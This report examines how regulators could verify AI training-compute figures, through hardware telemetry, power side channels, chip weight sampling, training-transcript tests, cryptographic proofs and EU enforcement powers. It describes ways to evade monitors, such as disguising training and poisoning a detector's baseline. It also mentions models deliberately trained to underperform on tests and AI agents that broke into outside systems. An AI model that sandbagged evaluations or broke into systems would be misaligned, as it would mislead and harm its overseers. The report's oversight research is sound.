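Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier that recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a cloud company with 10,000 non-training jobs a day would have to investigate about 300 false alarms daily. The company could adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but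 it would then miss more training.

They also disguised training in 20 ways and tested each disguise on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Detection fell below 90 per cent for five of them. The hardest to detect mixed small LoRA updates with ordinary use of the model, and the classifier identified about 43 per cent of these cases. The readings are useful to a cloud company monitoring a customer, because the customer can't alter them. A developer that owns its chips might be able to alter them, unless the hardware prevents it.

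An external sensor avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised training by mixing LoRA updates with inference, a classifier trained on other disguises caught 48 to 88 per cent of cases. Adding a rule that flags the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so hiding a large run this way would be expensive.

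In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. On a single chip, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need a way to combine alarms.

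The detector also depends on a clean recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, detection of one hidden run fell to zero, and the detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used a small model with 168 million parameters. Like Gargiulo and Kulp's, it required physical access to the chip.

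A more basic limitation for a compute ledger is that these detectors identify training, while generating synthetic data is inference. Even a perfect detector would classify Model A's January job as permitted work. It would do the same for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, and generating those can take most of the compute. The detector could confirm that a cluster supposedly serving customers was not training a model, but it would not count operations or show whether the generated text was later used as training data.

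### Finding a run that nobody declared

An authority looking for an unreported run can start with the companies able to carry one out. Erben and colleagues describe customer-identification rules modelled on those that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of compute. It would also establish the purpose of the work and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, included a version of these rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

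These rules would help find the unreported 2 × 10^25 run if an unfamiliar company had rented the chips. They would help little with the January omission, because the authority already knows who developed Model A.

Some companies own their chips, so the authority would also need a register of large clusters. The register could draw on company announcements, mandatory reports and sales records from chip vendors. Satellite images and electricity use could reveal unreported clusters, though Erben and colleagues would reserve intrusive monitoring for high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud.

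A register shows who had enough computing power to train a large model, but it doesn't show whether they trained one. For example, Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could complete an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours.

A site's total electricity use might help narrow this down. Training repeats the same steps at a regular pace, so its power use rises and falls rhythmically, whereas requests to a finished model (inference) arrive irregularly. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), inference produced more power variation than training in the relevant range of frequencies, but training's rhythm stood out about ten times as sharply. Real sites could be harder to read than simulated ones. Generating synthetic data would not produce this rhythm, so the January job would again look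 like ordinary use.

### Models that perform too well

An authority can also estimate compute from a finished model's test scores, much as Epoch AI does for models with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using such estimates to spot-check models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold. A model would deserve a closer look if it scored much better than models with that much compute normally do.

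The method is too coarse to detect the January omission. Pistillo and Villalobos use a relation in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Under that relation, if the January entry is left out, Model A's error is about 1.3 per cent lower than its declared compute would predict, which is close to the variation expected from chance. If a developer declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 2 × 10^25, the error would be about 19 per cent lower than expected, which an evaluator could detect.

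Even then, the high score could have an innocent explanation. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the rate cited earlier, a developer 18 months ahead of the comparison models would need only a quarter as much compute. Distillation from a strong teacher can also reduce the compute needed. A surprising score is therefore a reason to request records rather than evidence of a false declaration. Low scores can mislead too, because a dishonest developer could train the model to do badly on the tests.

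### Whistleblowers

Employees may know facts that are missing from the logs. An engineer at Model A's developer might know that the text generated in January went into Model A's training data, even though the job was labeled "research". Whether the compute counts depends on that fact, and most of the technical methods cannot establish it.

Under the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that this protection should cover staff at both AI developers and cloud companies, with secure and anonymous ways to report. An employee might reveal an unreported run, since many people would have worked on it. Whistleblowing is less likely to reveal an honest mistake in the ledger, because someone would have to know both what the job was for and that its entry was missing.

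### Sampling weights from chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that would address both tasks at once. It relies on the fact that a chip taking part in training holds some of the model's current weights in its memory. The system would work as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip saves a copy of those weights. It also records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that serves as its fingerprint.
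2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* for every run, consisting of the data in order, the settings and copies of the whole model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of who owns them. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For every hash they find, the developer has to provide a transcript that leads to those weights.
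5. The inspectors retrain a few short segments of the transcript and check that each ends close to the next saved copy.
6. Once they trust the transcript, they use it to calculate the training compute and check any other rules.

The number of inspections needed depends mostly on the size of the run and the number of chips the developer owns. The table gives Shavit's figures for detecting a run within 30 days with 90 per cent probability, assuming each chip saves its weights about once every ten days. The models in the last two rows are hypothetical.

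| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM, a Google model | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

A larger run needs fewer inspections because more of the chips take part. The figures are for runs that continue to at least twice the listed size, since a copy saved in the first half would not show that the run had exceeded that size. Catching every run of 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips would therefore take about 1,500 inspections a year, not 771. For an international regime with 10 million faster chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors,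 fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The system would handle a case like the unreported run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP well, because inspectors would probably find a hash from it and the developer would then have to explain the weights. Small jobs are much harder to detect. By the same arithmetic, finding an omitted fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take roughly 76,000 inspections a year. Model A's January job would have left copies of the generating model's weights, which do not change while it writes text. The copies could show that the chips had run that model, but not which dataset its output went into.

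Shavit also addresses a problem with model families: a developer could divide one long run into several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights, and report them as separate models. He proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. Legitimate updates do start from trained weights, so their transcripts would have to lead back to the original run, much like the weight links in a ledger graph.

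The proposal would require chips with secure software and tamper-evident packaging, but many of the hundreds of thousands already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary features. Governments would also have to track new chips from the factory to their owners. Some chips would be exempt because the same hardware also runs climate models and other scientific work. Shavit did not build or test the system, and Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the technology was not yet available.

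Confidentiality is another obstacle, since a transcript contains a developer's data, code and weights. Shavit proposes that the developer first hand over only hashes, then supply the originals to an isolated computer that both sides trust. Inspectors would learn whether the transcript passed without seeing its contents.

### Testing training transcripts

The least certain part of Shavit's system is the check that a transcript is genuine. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried several tests on small language models. The main test relies on the fact that, for a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has not seen. If a saved copy of the model lacks this advantage on the data it supposedly just trained on, the transcript is probably false.

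This test needed 1 per cent of the data, and the new checks together used about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional compute. The tests also detected a transcript that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the data from before it. A developer that concealed which earlier model it had started from might leave similar traces.

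Undeclared extra data is the closest match to an omitted ledger entry, and tests for it gave mixed results. The memory test could not detect it because the verifiers did not know what text to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent undeclared data from another source to one segment, the weights changed more than expected, and retraining confirmed that something was missing from the declared data. They acknowledge that a modest amount added to only a few segments would go undetected.

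The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. By 6PD, that is about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The EU threshold is about 1.5 million times higher. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging. However, the full method does not work for reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to fix the training data and their order in advance.

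### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a model used less than 10^25 FLOP while keeping its data and design secret, but such proofs have been far too slow. One system took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. By an earlier estimate, proving a whole run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

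In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint dated 3 June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design could reduce the training overhead to between 2 and 10 per cent. They estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029.

Their design checks random samples of a run instead of proving every operation:

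1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting weights, along with a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The auditor chooses some of the data at random. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step matches the published hashes.
3. During the run, the chips publish hashes of their intermediate results, and a device that the auditor controls records hashes of the traffic between servers.
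4. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats each one from saved weights and proves that the results match the recorded hashes.
5. Each proof updates a running count of FLOP and is valid only while the count stays below the declared maximum.

The running count would work much like a compute ledger with a built-in limit, except that the developer could not secretly change it. Sampling reduces the work of checking. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a calculation were wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random would have only about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing every error.

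Most of the 2 to 10 per cent comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time, which is necessary for repeating a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base this part on a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, where it added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. They apply the result to a 405-billion-parameter model, which they expect would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the last 100 steps. The estimate leaves out a common method of splitting a layer's calculations between chips. Making this method repeatable currently reduces communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

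The 36-month estimate is optimistic for a system with thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing such a proof for the backward pass, which nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol. The preprint is best read as a research plan with some early measurements, so a developer should not design its records around a particular delivery date.

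The design initially covers only the pre-training of dense models. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which the researchers want to add later. Within a covered run, the count should expose extra training steps. It would not include Model A's January job, because the developer generated the text before the run started, or the reinforcement learning planned for February. Even with perfect proof that pre-training used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an auditor would need ordinary records to work out whether the final total was 9.8 × 10^24 or 1.06 × 10^25.

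## Whether compute records are audited

The EU does not require developers to have their compute figures independently audited. The Commission can demand the records and fine a developer for false ones, but it decides when to check. Where US audit duties depend on a compute threshold, a developer that wrongly counts itself below the threshold may never face the audit that would find the mistake.

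### Who can demand the records in the EU

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It is the only authority that can (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so national regulators cannot open their own investigations into a model's compute.

The European Commission's main tool is the request for information. *Article 91*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, lets it request the documentation that developers must already keep, which includes training compute, and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. For the hypothetical Model A, it could request the whole ledger, the logs of the January data-generation job and the reasons for each exclusion. A developer's lawyers may send the reply, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

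The article covers requests to the model's provider and does not mention cloud companies or data suppliers, so under this power the Commission can get their records only through the developer. A developer that wants to be able to prove its figures should therefore make sure its contracts give it the right to those records.

The Commission's power to request records under Article 91 applies more clearly at some thresholds than at others. A developer that reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold for systemic risk, but it is still the provider of a general-purpose model, so the Commission can ask for its records and check the figure. A company that modifies someone else's model and claims to have used less than a third of the original compute is also claiming not to be a provider, and it is unclear whether the Commission could use Article 91 to test that claim.

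### Evaluations and inspections

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the reply to a request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

An evaluation can confirm only part of a compute figure. Article 92 allows access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. According to the law firm CMS, the draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, though the final version may differ.

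An expert with access to a model's weights can count its parameters, but the weights do not record how many tokens the model trained on. Suppose the developer of an invented model, Larch-Base, declares 12 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens instead, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The weights file is the same size in either case, so the expert would still need the training logs to check the declared figure.

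The AI Act also does not directly let the Commission interview people or inspect premises when it oversees general-purpose models, though the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act do in their areas, according to *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's note published by JD Supra. The note predates the Digital Omnibus. The amended Act does provide for inspections and interviews, but an article on the legal site Mondaq describes them as powers over AI *systems*, the products built on models.

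That distinction could be unclear in practice when the same company makes both an AI system and the model it runs on, as with a chatbot built on its developer's own model. The AI Office supervises such systems. Inspectors visiting the company about its chatbot might come across compute records, but it is uncertain whether they could use the visit to investigate the model's training.

| Power | What it can show about compute | Main limit |
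|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The ledger, logs, method and exclusions | The developer supplies the evidence |
| Evaluation of the model | Parameters and design, if experts get the weights or code | Does not by itself show the amount of training |
| Inspection of premises | Possibly original logs and hardware | Applies to AI systems rather than models |

### What a false figure costs

The maximum fine is the same as for failing to notify. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, it is 3 per cent of turnover rather than €15 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

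The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the Commission finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Reporting a compute figure that is too low could fall under two of the several grounds it lists. The developer could be supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to an Article 91 request, and could also be breaching the Act's own rules, for example by not notifying the Commission of a model above the threshold.

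Suppose Model A's developer carries out the February run and the Commission then asks for the cumulative total. The developer reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.06 × 10^25 because nobody recorded the January job. The difference is 8 per cent of the reported figure, well within the 30 per cent margin the guidelines allow.

Relying on that margin as a defence would be risky, because it is meant for measurement error. A developer that forgets a job run on its own chips has failed to keep proper records, which the Commission might well call negligent. A developer that had logged the job but misjudged its utilisation would have a much better case.

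The size of a fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. Before deciding, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 contains more detailed rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says the regulation covers how experts are selected, how a company sees the file on its case and how long the Commission has to act, and that it took effect on 10 August 2026. A developer should keep its compute records for at least as long as the Commission could still fine it over them.

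A dispute about Model A would probably unfold like this:

1. The AI Office notices something odd, such as a data-generating model in the documentation with no matching compute.
2. It raises the question informally with the developer.
3. If the answer does not settle the matter, the Commission sends an Article 91 request for the ledger and logs.
4. If those are insufficient, the AI Office consults the Board and evaluates the model, perhaps with outside experts.
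5. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, hears the developer and decides whether to impose a fine.

Most disagreements would probably end at the informal stage. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission had been holding these dialogues for a year before the formal powers took effect.

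### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its formal powers in August 2026, but published accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August.

The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because the press had already reported them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirming that the Commission had used its powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests the same day. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that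 weekend, which may explain the confusion. No Commission document confirms the exact day, but 24 August fits the other evidence.

One group of requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor use after release. The other group went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. According to Euractiv, these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

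Officials have not publicly named training compute as a topic of the questionnaires. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the questionnaires concerned mostly safety and copyright, so they may also have covered other topics. The questionnaires are not public, and it is unconfirmed whether any asked for a compute figure.

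Mätzler's account hints that compute mattered at least indirectly. In his view, the requests show that the AI Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Both tests rely on compute, so a developer without a compute estimate would struggle to show that it had checked. He also reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Someone therefore had to decide which companies belonged in that group, probably using figures the companies had supplied.

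The title of the requests, "Simple request for information", could mislead a developer about whether it has to answer. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 has no such exception for AI models, so the provider must supply the information. Euractiv describes a more lenient practice, in which the Commission sends a second request before a company that ignored the first risks a fine, but a developer would be unwise to wait for the second request.

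By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies from more than 30 companies, including some in China, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request comes before any formal investigation and does not mean that a company has broken the law. No results from this first round have been confirmed.

The Commission has also threatened much stronger measures, though not over compute. After incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be an extreme response to an arithmetic error, but it is more plausible if a developer had used a false compute figure to avoid assessing a dangerous model.

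### Why a correction might not become public

It is unconfirmed whether any authority has audited, corrected or penalised a compute figure, or whether a developer and a regulator have disagreed over whether a model had crossed a threshold. Such a disagreement could easily stay private. If the AI Office found the missing January entry during a compliance dialogue, Model A's developer could correct its total and notify the Commission without any public decision. The Commission did not name the companies that received its first formal requests.

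Developers use EU SEND to submit notifications and to ask the European Commission to reassess a model's classification. The Commission says this secure platform protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of documents. The AI Office therefore has a reliable record of what each developer claimed and when, although the platform does not check whether the compute figures are correct. If a developer reported a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in March and then gave it as 1.1 × 10^25 in a September reply, the AI Office could ask how the total had fallen.

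Outsiders can also prompt an examination. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Those companies have a legal right to complain about a model's provider, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an Article 91 request, according to Mondaq. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to send an Article 91 request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

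### Checks inside the company

Signatories of the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance usually means independently checking whether the other roles are working.

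These roles concern managing risk rather than the accuracy of compute figures. They also belong to the rules for models with systemic risk, so they do not help when a developer has mistakenly put a model below the threshold. However, a company that already has someone in an assurance role could ask that person to check the ledger too, including the entries for its smaller models.

For that check, the reviewer could simply pick ten jobs from the chip logs and look for each one in the ledger, then pick ten ledger entries and trace them back to the logs. The first step is more important because only it can find jobs missing from the ledger. For Model A, a random sample of ten jobs might still miss the January job, so the reviewer should begin with the largest jobs.

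### American audit clauses

Illinois's SB 315 is the American measure most likely to lead to audits of compute ledgers. It reportedly provides for annual independent audits from 2028, but the bill's status and the scope of those audits are unconfirmed. The status and scope of two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, are also unconfirmed.

Whether an audit clause covers compute depends on what the auditor has to assess. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures without looking at any FLOP counts. Assessing compliance with the whole law, however, may require checking which of the developer's models the law covers, and therefore checking their compute. A developer reading SB 315, or any later audit law, should first check which kind of assessment it requires.

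Even a broad audit clause may miss the developers whose figures matter most. An audit duty limited to models above the California and New York threshold would cover a company that reports 1.1 × 10^26 but not one that reports 9.5 × 10^25, although a missing entry is more likely to change the second company's legal position. A legislature could set a lower threshold for audits than for the other duties, or let a regulator demand records from any large developer, as the Commission can.

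The penalty for a false compute figure also depends on how the law is worded. A company that miscounted and published nothing would be liable under a law that penalises failure to publish a required safety document, but might not be under one that penalises only false statements about a model's risks. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal penalty for a false figure.

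### Whether audits would be worth the cost

The main argument for auditing is that developers calculate the figures that determine whether they have the heavier duties. A company just below a threshold saves money if its total stays there, and it also chooses the utilisation figure, classifies the jobs and decides what to exclude. Even honest engineers will probably recheck an unwelcome total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP more carefully than one of 9.8 × 10^24, so the remaining errors will tend to make totals too low.

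An audit could also protect the developer. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, a company that paid an independent expert to check its ledger would have good evidence that it took care, even if the expert missed something.

The main argument against auditing compute records is that for many models an audit would change nothing. If a developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure would have to be less than a fifth of that to fall below the EU threshold. The developer has already accepted the duties that apply above the threshold, so checking its total more closely would do little for safety, although it could matter for the American threshold or for a company planning to modify the model.

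Regulators also have other work to do. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

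Auditing every ledger would occupy roughly seven people for a year, or about a sixth of the safety staff, if each ledger took two people two weeks to check. This estimate uses Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. The two weeks are an assumption, and a ledger with many derived models could take much longer.

Some campaigners would probably rather regulators used those people elsewhere. In July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early and actively. Touzet wanted regulators to focus on the few companies developing the most capable models. Those models are likely to be far above the threshold, so their compute totals least need an audit.

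An auditor would see chip purchases, training methods and perhaps release plans, all of which would be useful to competitors. The European Commission can already demand this information and has to protect it, which weakens the confidentiality objection to audits in the EU. The concern is more serious for private auditors, who may work for several competing developers.

The best compromise is probably to audit only models whose regulatory status could change as a result. For the EU threshold, that means models reported somewhat below 10^25 FLOP. A lower limit of 5 × 10^24 would include a model that was really over the threshold even if its developer had left out half of the compute. The AI Office could start by requesting the compute figure and a description of how it was calculated for each model it believes is in that range, and ask for logs only when the description leaves out something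 such as synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Article 91 already allows the Commission to request this information.
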